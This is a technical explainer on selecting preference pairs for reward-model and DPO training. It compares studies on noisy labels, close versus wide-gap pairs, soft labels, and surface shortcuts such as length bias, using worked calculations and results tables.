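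The researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the weakest fifth of pairs and retrained, which made those pairs about as useful as ordinary ones. This adds little to the first result, though they present it as further confirmation that the labels were wrong. Swapping every label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of every score, which the network can do by flipping the sign of its last layer. A set of pairs that trains a model to 40% accuracy should therefore train one to about 60% after the swap. Both results show that these labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, which could happen because the labels are mistakes or because a minority of raters had consistently different tastes.

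Correcting the labels did help the policy on harmful prompts, but not on requests for help. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, compares policies trained with and without the swap on 100 prompts of each kind. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with corrected labels 66 times and the ordinary one 10 times. On requests for help, each won 20 times and the rest were ties. The paper also repeats the ranking on a dataset of summaries, where only about 15% of pairs had a negative strength, and finds a similar pattern across the ten parts.

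### Why the clearest tenth was not the best

The strongest tenth of the pairs has the most reliable labels, yet it did not produce the best reward model. During training on these pairs, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned surface patterns instead of more general features. In the singer's-address pair, for example, the refusal begins with "No" and the disclosure with "Yes", so a model could tell them apart by their first word without learning anything about privacy. The loss curves are consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion but do not prove it, because the researchers did not identify which patterns the model had learned.

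Repetition probably contributed too. The curves for the ten parts run for 2,000 steps, which at the stated batch size of 32 is 64,000 pairs, or about four passes through each part. Four passes over the same consistent labels give a model more time than the usual single pass to lower its loss by inflating its scores.

The shortfall was also modest. In the published plots, models trained on only the strongest tenth of the data had validation accuracy between about 61% and 68%, depending on the loss and the training step, while a model trained on everything peaked at about 70%. Training on that tenth therefore gave more than half of the improvement over guessing that training on all the data gave.

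### How soft labels helped

An ordinary label sets the target probability for the chosen answer at 1, which no finite margin can reach. *Label smoothing* replaces this with a lower target t, known as a soft label. For a margin m, the loss becomes

loss = −t × log σ(m) − (1 − t) × log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is σ(m) − t, so training on the pair stops increasing the margin when σ(m) equals t. If t is 0.8, that happens at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Above that margin, training reduces it. The loss on such a pair never falls below 0.50, so the model can no longer bring it close to zero by widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly.

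Wang and colleagues tried a setting of 0.8 on the strongest tenth of the pairs, apparently as the target for the chosen answer. This kept the training loss from collapsing and improved accuracy early in training, but the later version of their paper reports that accuracy slipped afterwards. That target may be too low for these pairs, since GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of their labels. A target of 0.956 would allow a margin of 3.1 between the two answers' scores.

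The best results came from setting each pair's target to σ(strength), which is 0.73 for a strength of 1 and 0.98 for a strength of 4. The new model therefore learns to reproduce the average margins of the original ten models. Because those ten had trained on the full dataset, a model trained this way on the strongest tenth of the pairs also learns indirectly from the other nine tenths. Its improvement is good evidence for soft labels, but it doesn't show how much a model can learn from the strongest tenth alone.

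### Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps

Developers want a better policy, and accuracy on held-out pairs is only a proxy for that. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on the policy directly in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and used it to score both answers in each pair. They then trained new reward models on subsets of 40% to 90% of the pairs, keeping those with the largest absolute score differences, and trained control models on random subsets of the same sizes.

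Each reward model then guided reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policy's answers with the human-chosen answers for 512 test prompts. The table shows how often the policy's answer won, with the share of training pairs in brackets. The first results column is for the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Starting policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best widest-gap subset |
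|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The widest-gap subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points. They also beat the full dataset, but that comparison is somewhat biased in their favor because the table reports the best of six subset sizes against a single run on all the data. A win rate of 70% on 512 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so picking the best of six could add two or three points by luck. That is too little to explain the gain of nearly 10 points for Llama 2, but it makes the 5-point gain for OpenLLaMA less certain. The comparison with random subsets is fairer, because Lin and colleagues chose the best of those in the same way.

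DPO experiments gave similar results. Lin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 on the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps and got a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 66.8% when they used all the pairs. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three levels by the difference in ratings, and DPO also gave higher win rates when trained on the pairs with larger differences.

For the two larger base models, win rates fell when Lin and colleagues kept fewer than about half of the pairs. They suspect that the remaining preferences were so uniform that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of them. Too little data is a less likely cause, at least for Llama 2, because a random 40% of the pairs worked as well as the full dataset. The smallest base model, by contrast, did best with 40%, the lowest share tested.

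### Higher confidence is not higher accuracy

The filtered reward models produced better policies but were hardly any more accurate. Lin and colleagues tested their Llama 2 reward models on 1,000 held-out pairs and found similar accuracy whatever share of the data they trained on. They emphasise a different measure, "calibrated accuracy", which rose as they removed narrow-gap pairs and fell as they removed random ones.

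To calculate calibrated accuracy, they convert each margin into a probability with the logistic function and take the average. This is the model's mean confidence in the labelled answers, and it can rise without any change in how the model ranks them. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every margin is either 1 or −1. Its calibrated accuracy is 0.59. If all its scores double, its calibrated accuracy rises to 0.65, although it still gets the same pairs wrong. Training on clear pairs tends to widen margins because fewer labels contradict one another, so calibrated accuracy was likely to rise whether or not the reward model improved.

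The wider margins alone might explain some of the higher win rates. In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy moves further towards high-scoring answers. Unless a developer adjusts the penalty for each reward model, a comparison of the resulting policies partly measures how spread out the scores are.

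Another possibility is that the filtered reward models were better and the accuracy test failed to detect it. The test labels in HH-RLHF come from the same source as the training labels and have similar errors. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model reached higher peak accuracy than their noise-corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. They attribute the ordinary model's apparent advantage to learning the raters' errors. Repeating Lin and colleagues' experiment with cleaned test labels and equally spread scores would show which explanation matters more.

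### An error formula that overstates the harm of close pairs

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for wide gaps. If many judges labelled the same pair, a share p would prefer the better answer. The ideal loss would average over all their choices:

ideal loss = −p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−m)

Most datasets have only one label per pair. If that label favours the better answer, the actual loss is −log σ(m). Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) is simply m, the difference between the two losses is

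ideal loss − actual loss = (1 − p) × m

The paper squares this difference, averages it over the dataset and treats the result as the error from having only one label per pair. Its formula for the average is

error = average of (1 − p)² × average of m²

Lin and colleagues conclude from this that the error is smallest when preferences are strong and consistent across the dataset. But an average of products equals the product of the averages only when the two factors are uncorrelated, and here both depend on the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p equals σ(m), so 1 − p shrinks as m grows.

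In a pair-by-pair calculation, a close pair contributes very little. The squared difference is the square of the expected loss in quality from the last section, so it is zero at an exact tie, peaks at 0.078 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 4.

The paper's formula can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose that half the pairs are exact ties and the other half have a gap of 4. The true average is 0.0026, but the formula gives 1.00, nearly 400 times as much. The ties contribute nothing to the true average, so deleting them would double it to 0.0052. According to the formula, deleting them would cut the error by more than 99%.

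The calculation also leaves out the cases in which the single label is inverted. Including them makes the expected squared difference m² × p × (1 − p), which is the last section's formula for the information in one comparison. By this measure, the pairs with the most error are also the most informative, so a small error is not a good reason to prefer a pair, and the case for filtering has to rest on the experiments.

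### Why narrow-gap pairs did worse than guessing

Lin and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried keeping the pairs with the narrowest gaps, and the resulting reward models had accuracy below 50%. Narrow gaps alone should not cause this. A reward model trained on equally good answers with random labels would learn nothing useful and score about 50%, and with even slightly better labels it should score higher. To fall reliably below 50%, a model has to learn from labels that are wrong more often than right.

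The published averages imply that the 40% of pairs left out of the best Llama 2 subset had a mean gap of about 0.37. If the Bradley-Terry model held and the scores were accurate, about 59% of labels at that gap would be right. But when GPT-4 judged a sample of 512 training pairs, it agreed with fewer than half of the labels in the fifth with the narrowest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the widest gaps.

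Inverted labels collect at the bottom of the ranking by Wang and colleagues because strength is negative when the models contradict the label. The gap used by Lin and colleagues has no sign, so a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label should count as a wide-gap pair. Inverted labels still collect at the narrow end, probably because the first reward model had already trained on these pairs. Suppose the model would score the better answer 0.6 points higher without training on the pair, and that training moves the margin 0.6 points towards the label. A correct label then widens the gap to 1.2 and the pair probably survives the filter, while an inverted label reduces the gap to zero and the filter removes the pair.

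Both rankings therefore partly sort pairs by whether their labels are right. A developer who removes the weak pairs removes mislabeled pairs along with close ones, and neither study measures how much of the benefit comes from each. Collecting several new labels for each weak pair would help to separate the two. If judges consistently reversed the original label, the pair could go back into the dataset with the correct one, and if they split evenly, the pair would be a close one.

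### Choosing pairs with a trusted scorer

A cleaner comparison needs a measure of the gap that does not come from the training labels. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an *oracle* reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They called a pair easy if the oracle's scores for the two answers were far apart, and compared easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

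Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full dataset, with about one fifth as much training. This makes it less likely that clear pairs did well in the earlier studies only because the filters removed inverted labels. The advantage also persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, which matters because no developer has an oracle that gives the true reward.

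The advantage was greatest for smaller base models, and Lin and colleagues' smallest model also did best with the most heavily filtered data. One plausible reason is that larger models can already recognise most bad answers before reward training, so they have less to learn from clear pairs. If so, results from models of 3 to 7 billion parameters may overstate the value of clear pairs for the much larger models that leading developers now train.

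Choosing the easiest fifth saves training time, but the developer must first obtain and score all the pairs. If training on that fifth only matches training on the whole set, the other pairs are redundant rather than harmful, and deleting pairs the developer already owns saves only computing time. Some experiments support the opposite choice. For example, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small reward gaps and reports that this produces better reward models.

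## Why do some studies find that close pairs teach more?

Studies that favor close pairs usually select pairs that are hard for some model, meaning that the model gives both answers similar scores or scores the worse one higher. Many of those pairs may still have a wide quality gap. Separating the quality gap from the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores, removes much of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it. Most experiments on hard pairs also train policies with DPO, which can fail on close pairs in ways that a reward model cannot.

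### The best evidence for small gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* has the most direct evidence, because its researchers trained reward models as well as DPO policies. They relied on the fact that a DPO policy can double as a scorer. Its *implicit reward* for an answer y to a prompt x is

implicit reward = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy writes the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before DPO, and β is a constant that controls how strongly DPO resists drifting from the starting policy. The *implicit reward gap* is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. If DPO made the chosen answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer 5 times as likely, the gap at a β of 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

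The researchers used a public 8-billion-parameter DPO policy to calculate this gap for every pair in four datasets, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each subset and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each table cell gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly after training on the selected 10%, a random 10% and all pairs, in that order. The Chat-Hard category has trick questions and answers that differ subtly.

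| Dataset | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.7 / 78.7 / 82.0 | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 80.6 / 77.0 / 79.1 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 |
| Skywork | 88.0 / 86.6 / 86.0 | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 84.5 / 77.8 / 80.1 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 81.0 / 78.4 / 79.5 | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 76.3 / 73.8 / 74.2 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 |
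| RLHFlow | 80.6 / 71.5 / 72.9 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 82.2 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 |

Reward models trained on the selected small-gap pairs scored higher than those trained on an equal number of random pairs on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points overall, and by 2.5 points in a further test on HH-RLHF. The biggest gains were on Chat-Hard. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend the opposite, keeping pairs with large margins. In the same reward-model test, a version of their rule also beat random selection, but it scored 1.3 to 2.8 points below small-gap selection on three datasets and tied on the fourth.

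RewardBench has about 3,000 test pairs, so a score near 72% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and the smallest of these gains could be chance. The 4.0-point gain on Skywork is less likely to be chance.

Models trained on the selected pairs scored higher overall than models trained on the full dataset only on SHP, and they always scored lower on reasoning. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected pairs. A random 10% of the data gave only 63.4%, so most of that loss came from having less data. On RLHFlow, however, reasoning accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the selected pairs than with random ones.

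### Small according to which model?

The paper justifies its rule with the gradient weight, which among correctly ranked pairs is largest when the gap is zero. But the paper measures the gap under the policy that selects the pairs, while the gradient weight depends on the gap under the reward model that trains on them. A pair that the policy cannot rank may already have a wide margin under the reward model.

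The rule also ranks gaps by signed value, so the lowest gaps are the most negative, not those nearest zero. Unless the selecting policy agreed with more than 90% of the labels, every pair it selected had a negative gap, meaning the policy ranked the rejected answer higher. Agreement that high is unlikely, since the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues contradicted about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF even after training on them.

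When a policy favors the rejected answer, either the policy or the label is wrong. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, reward models trained on them should have scored below 50% on RewardBench, but they scored between 70% and 76%. So probably most of the labels were right and the policy had misjudged the pairs. The researchers did not measure quality separately, so some of those pairs may have been near-ties and others may have had wide quality gaps. Their study is good evidence that reward models learn a lot from pairs that a DPO policy gets wrong, but much weaker evidence about near-ties.

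Implicit rewards are a poor guide to how other models score quality. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared implicit margins on UltraFeedback with a separate reward model's margins and found only a weak correlation. Many pairs had a large positive margin by one measure and a strongly negative one by the other. But implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter policy correlated strongly. Similarly, in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*, Skywork reward models scored within about a point of one another whichever of three policies was used to select the pairs. The same pairs seem to be hard for different DPO policies, but those pairs need not be close in quality.

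Answer length explains part of the result. An implicit reward sums one term per token, so long answers tend to produce large gaps in either direction, and the answers selected from Skywork were about 7% longer than average. Selecting the longest 10% of pairs gave an overall score of 73.0%, and its gain over random selection was a little over a quarter of the gain from small-gap selection.

Ratings can also mislead. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two answers to an instruction with six requirements. One answer meets the first three and the other the last three, so their total scores tie even though they differ on every requirement. A close pair like this can be very informative, as the earlier example of accuracy and brevity showed.

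Their remedy is to rewrite the prompt. If the chosen answer exceeds a 200-word limit, for example, they change the limit to a minimum of 200 words. The chosen answer then meets every requirement, which turns a close pair into a clear one without any new answers. On a test of following system instructions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this variant of DPO scored 4.6 points higher than one trained with ordinary DPO.

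### Near-ties and wrong labels

Deng and colleagues tested near-ties and negative margins separately, in DPO experiments with a 3-billion-parameter policy. Each run used the 2,000 pairs with the most positive margins, the margins nearest to zero, or the most negative margins. The external margin in the table comes from a separate reward model, and the implicit margin comes from a small DPO policy. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

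| DPO training pairs | Summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, nearest zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, nearest zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
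| High on both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Policies trained on near-ties did 3 to 10 points worse than those trained on random pairs. Policies trained on the most negative pairs, which a scorer ranked against the label, did roughly 15 to 57 points worse. Training loss fell as quickly on negative pairs as on positive ones, so a fast-falling loss doesn't show that the labels are right. On near-ties, the loss levelled off at a higher value.

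Neither margin was reliable by itself. On the summaries, training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins worked much worse than training on random pairs. Training on pairs that scored well on both margins gave the best or nearly the best results on all three datasets.

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs harm DPO even when the labels are correct. They measure a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, which is its average DPO loss under three policies, each trained on a half of the data that excludes the pair. Leaving out the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs improved policies built on four base models, on two datasets. To check whether wrong labels caused the harm, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of one dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

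That check doesn't rule out a large minority of wrong labels, because reversing all the labels reduces errors only when more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of those labels were inverted, reversing them all would raise the share to 70%. The measure also gives higher scores to disagreements than to near-ties. An exact tie has a DPO loss of 0.69, and a pair can exceed that only if the policy ranks it against the label.

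### Harder pairs for larger models

Gao and colleagues conclude that some pairs are too hard for a given model, regardless of their labels. In DPO experiments with 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, they sorted about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard and trained on them in that order. A curve fitted to the policy's win rate peaked after 64% of the pairs for the smallest model and 81% for the largest.

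This is plausible, because a model that cannot do the arithmetic in the calendar example can reduce its loss on that pair only by memorising it or relying on some irrelevant difference. A larger model might learn to check the date. The oracle study in the last section also found that easy pairs had the greatest advantage for smaller models.

But *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of this kind. Its 2-billion-parameter reward models benefited from pairs that a policy four times their size had misjudged. Scoring answers may take less ability than writing them, or the mistakes of the policy used to select the pairs may have had little to do with difficulty.

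Other researchers have also had mixed results when filtering by validation loss. Pang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Filtering raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the instruction-tuned version of that model, the length-controlled rate was 3.3% with filtering and 19.5% with ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and unsuitable training settings could cause a drop that large.

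### When too few pairs remain

Even a good rule for selecting pairs can discard too many of them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) sampled two answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter policy. An AI judge, helped by small checking programs, scored the answers against a list of requirements written for that prompt. The paper then trained the policy with DPO, normally on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement.

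They also tried other cut-offs, and compared differences on one requirement with differences in the total score. When they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the two measures gave almost the same results. When they discarded the 90% with the smallest differences, performance fell sharply on both tests of instruction-following with either measure. They infer that some harder pairs are worth keeping.

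The inference is uncertain because the training set also shrank to a tenth of its size, and the experiment did not include a randomly chosen tenth for comparison. The policy may have had too little training. Under the main recipe's settings (about 130,000 prompts, batches of 1,024 pairs and two passes over the data), a 10% subset allows only about 25 training steps, compared with about 100 for the usual 40%.

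Keeping only the hardest pairs can fail too. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* reports that a reward model trained on the 5% of SHP pairs with the lowest gaps scored 62.8% overall, compared with 70.6% using 10% of the pairs and 71.1% using 15%. Inverted labels are a more likely cause than a shortage of data. They were most common among the pairs with the lowest gaps, and the 5% subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the random UltraFeedback subset that scored 70.2%.

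### What a policy needs from a pair

Some of the trouble with close pairs is specific to DPO. Training can widen the margin between two similar answers while making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability lost through this effect, called *likelihood displacement*, goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. A reward model cannot fail this way because it doesn't generate answers, and lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

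Pang and colleagues' remedy also works only for policies. They used DPO on pairs whose ratings differed by at least half a point. For the remaining 7,400 or so, they ignored the rejected answers and trained the policy to imitate the chosen ones. On the Llama 3 model, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, although part of the gain came from sorting the pairs from easy to hard. When they raised the threshold to 1.5 points, which moved about half the dataset from DPO to imitation, the win rate dropped to 3.8%.

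The close pairs helped here because they contained good answers to copy. A reward model learns only which answer in a pair should score higher, not how to write one, so these experiments give no reason to expect that close pairs will improve a reward model.

A policy also benefits when the chosen answer is excellent, whatever the gap between it and the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They kept the best answer, the worst, and the five that scored closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate DPO policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. Among three pairings with the same gap of two standard deviations, the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model rose from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 47.8% as both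 answers got better.

They could also vary the gap while always choosing the best answer:

| Rejected answer in DPO training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9% |
| One above | 38.1% |
| At the mean | 47.7% |
| One below | 47.8% |
| Two below | 48.1% |
| Worst of 200 | 43.1% |

The narrowest gap also did worst on the other three base models, and an answer two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the worst answer. Best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. It is unclear whether reward-model developers should also avoid the worst answer. Pairing the best of 30 answers with the worst was the second-best rule in the reward-model experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, though the worst of 30 is usually less extreme than the worst of 200.

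### A wide gap that the model has not learned

The preference for wide quality gaps and the preference for small margins are compatible. As the earlier arithmetic on inverted labels showed, the pushes from correct and inverted labels cancel when the margin equals the true gap. With a true gap of g and a current margin of m, they combine to

average push = σ(g) − σ(m)

The table uses 4 for a wide gap or margin and 0.5 for a narrow one. The examples are invented.

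| Quality gap | Current margin | Example | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Narrow | Dosage advice, identical except that one answer says 2.5 ml and the other 25 ml | +0.36 |
| Wide | Wide | A workable soup recipe and a page of random characters | 0 |
| Narrow | Narrow | Two equally warm birthday messages | 0 |
| Narrow | Wide | Two equally good explanations, one of them in bullet points, which the model overrates | −0.36 |

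A developer looking for wide quality gaps would pick the dosage and soup pairs, while one looking for small margins would pick the dosage and birthday pairs. The model has much to learn from the dosage pair but almost nothing to learn from the other two.

Neither would pick the bullet-point pair, although the reward model is as wrong about it as about the dosage pair. Labels on such pairs reduce an inflated margin, but it takes many of them. This is a good argument for keeping some close pairs in a reward-model dataset, but experiments that select pairs with small margins do not test it.

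Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, turn the overlap between the two preferences into a selection rule for training policies. Their *alignment potential* compares a reward model's estimate of the quality gap with the policy's current implicit margin:

alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |implicit margin|

With the numbers in the table, it is 3.5 for the dosage pair, 0 for the soup and birthday pairs, and −3.5 for the bullet-point pair.

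They tested the rule mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. Each rule kept 40% of the pairs in the same dataset, or about 24,000. Choosing pairs with wide reward-model gaps beat random selection, and so did choosing pairs with small implicit margins. Alignment potential beat both, and its length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher than random selection's for one base model and 6.2 points higher for the other.

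The absolute values in the formula guard against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favored the correct answer by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the potential would be 6.2 + 5.5, or 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average calculated the same way. With them, it is 6.2 − 5.5, or 0.7, which is below the average of 1.3, so the mislabeled pair is unlikely to be selected.

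The drawback of this protection is that the rule also discards correctly labeled pairs that the policy confidently gets wrong, which are probably the pairs that helped most in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*. The developer must also choose β, which sets the scale of the implicit margin. With β near zero, the rule picks pairs with wide quality gaps, and with a very large β, it picks pairs with small implicit margins.

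### Conflicts that remain

Two of the DPO results still conflict. Both groups trained policies on the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit margins. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*, those pairs did slightly better than random ones, with a length-controlled win rate of 18.4% against 17.5%. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, they did much worse, with a raw win rate of 37.0% against 82.9% on an easier version of the same test. Deng and colleagues used about 3% of the dataset and the other group used 10%, so the larger subset may have diluted the most harmful pairs. The groups also used different base models and different policies to select the pairs, and neither paper shows which difference mattered.

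A similar conflict between two studies of reward models is easier to explain. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on the weakest fifth of HH-RLHF did worse than guessing. In the other study, a reward model trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps scored 70.5% on RewardBench. A label that Wang's ten models still disagreed with after training was very likely wrong, whereas disagreement from a single DPO policy is much weaker evidence of a mistake. The studies also used different tests, and rater errors affect only the test drawn from HH-RLHF.

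Nobody has settled whether correctly labeled near-ties improve a reward model. An experiment could test this by having several judges label every pair, then replacing clear pairs with near-ties while keeping the number of pairs and the variety of answers the same. Running it at several model sizes would also show whether the capacity limit that Gao and colleagues found in DPO applies to reward models.

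## When does a reward model learn a surface difference instead of quality?

A reward model learns a surface difference when that difference predicts the labels about as well as quality does, and the two favor different answers in too few training pairs. This is especially likely with clear pairs. Their labels record which answer is better but not why, and a much better answer usually also differs in length, layout and tone, and often in which model wrote it. A reward model can bring its training loss close to zero by using any of these *surface features*, without learning anything about quality. This is probably part of why training on the strongest tenth of HH-RLHF did not produce the best reward model.

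### Two features that always agree

Suppose a reward model sees only the quality and length of an answer:

score = w_q × quality + w_l × length

In every training pair, the chosen answer is 3 units higher in quality and 3 units longer. The margin is 3 × w_q + 3 × w_l, where w_q and w_l are the weights on quality and length, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount. If they start at zero, they stay equal however long training lasts.

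When the weights on quality and length both reach 1, the clear pairs have a margin of 6 and a loss of 0.0025, so training appears to have succeeded. But if the better answer in another pair leads by 0.5 in quality and is shorter by 1, the margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the worse answer gets the higher score. More clear pairs will not correct this, because their gradient weight has fallen to 0.0025 and the small updates they still produce raise both weights equally. If both weights reached 2, the margin on this pair would be −1.

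The remedy is to add *opposed* pairs, in which the better answer leads by 3 in quality but is shorter by 3. When quality and length both have a weight of 1, such a pair has a margin of zero and a gradient weight of 0.5, about 200 times that of a clear pair. Training on it raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on length. The table shows the results of mixing in opposed pairs from the start and training in small steps, measured when the original clear pairs reach a margin of 6.

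| Share of opposed pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Margin on the test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| 10% | 1.63 | 0.37 | +0.44 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

About 2% is enough for the model to rank the test pair correctly. Above 50%, the weight on length turns negative, so the model penalizes answers for being long.

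Opposed pairs are also clear, since the better answer still leads by 3 in quality. The original data caused trouble because all its pairs were clear in the same way.

If a model has already learned to reward length, pairs of equal length correct it much more slowly than opposed pairs do. They leave the length weight at 1, so the quality weight has to rise above 2. If those pairs also have a quality lead of 3, that takes about 90 times as much training as lowering the length weight with opposed pairs. Matching lengths from the beginning avoids the problem because the length weight stays at zero.

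Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove a more general version of the first row. If quality and a surface feature are perfectly correlated in the data, shifting weight from one to the other leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so no number of such pairs can show which of the two the judges cared about. Real correlations are weaker, but a model can still rely on them. As Liu and colleagues point out, if 80% of chosen answers are longer than their rivals, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

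A neural network can use thousands of features, and it may learn some faster than others. Length is probably much easier to compute than the correctness of a dosage. If so, the equal weights in the example understate how much a reward model would rely on length.

### Length and other known shortcuts

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

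A good test of length bias varies length while holding correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this with school math problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026). For each problem, they collected an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

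Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models, and none passed. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models made the opposite mistake and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected. The two-feature example behaves the same way when more than half of the pairs are opposed.

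The correlation between score and length is a poor substitute for a test like this. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that overcorrected. A model can penalize padding and still show a positive correlation, because some answers are longer for good reasons.

Reward models can also learn to favor a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, though a developer would want the opposite.

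### What strong-over-weak pairs teach

DPO can make a model greatly exaggerate a small surface difference. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. Before training, the policy wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Afterward it wrote 81.1, making a heading out of almost every word, because it had learned to prefer more headings rather than exactly three. Training it only to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4.

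Geng and colleagues see this as good news, because the same thing can happen with quality. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The policy's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the far more expensive Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0.

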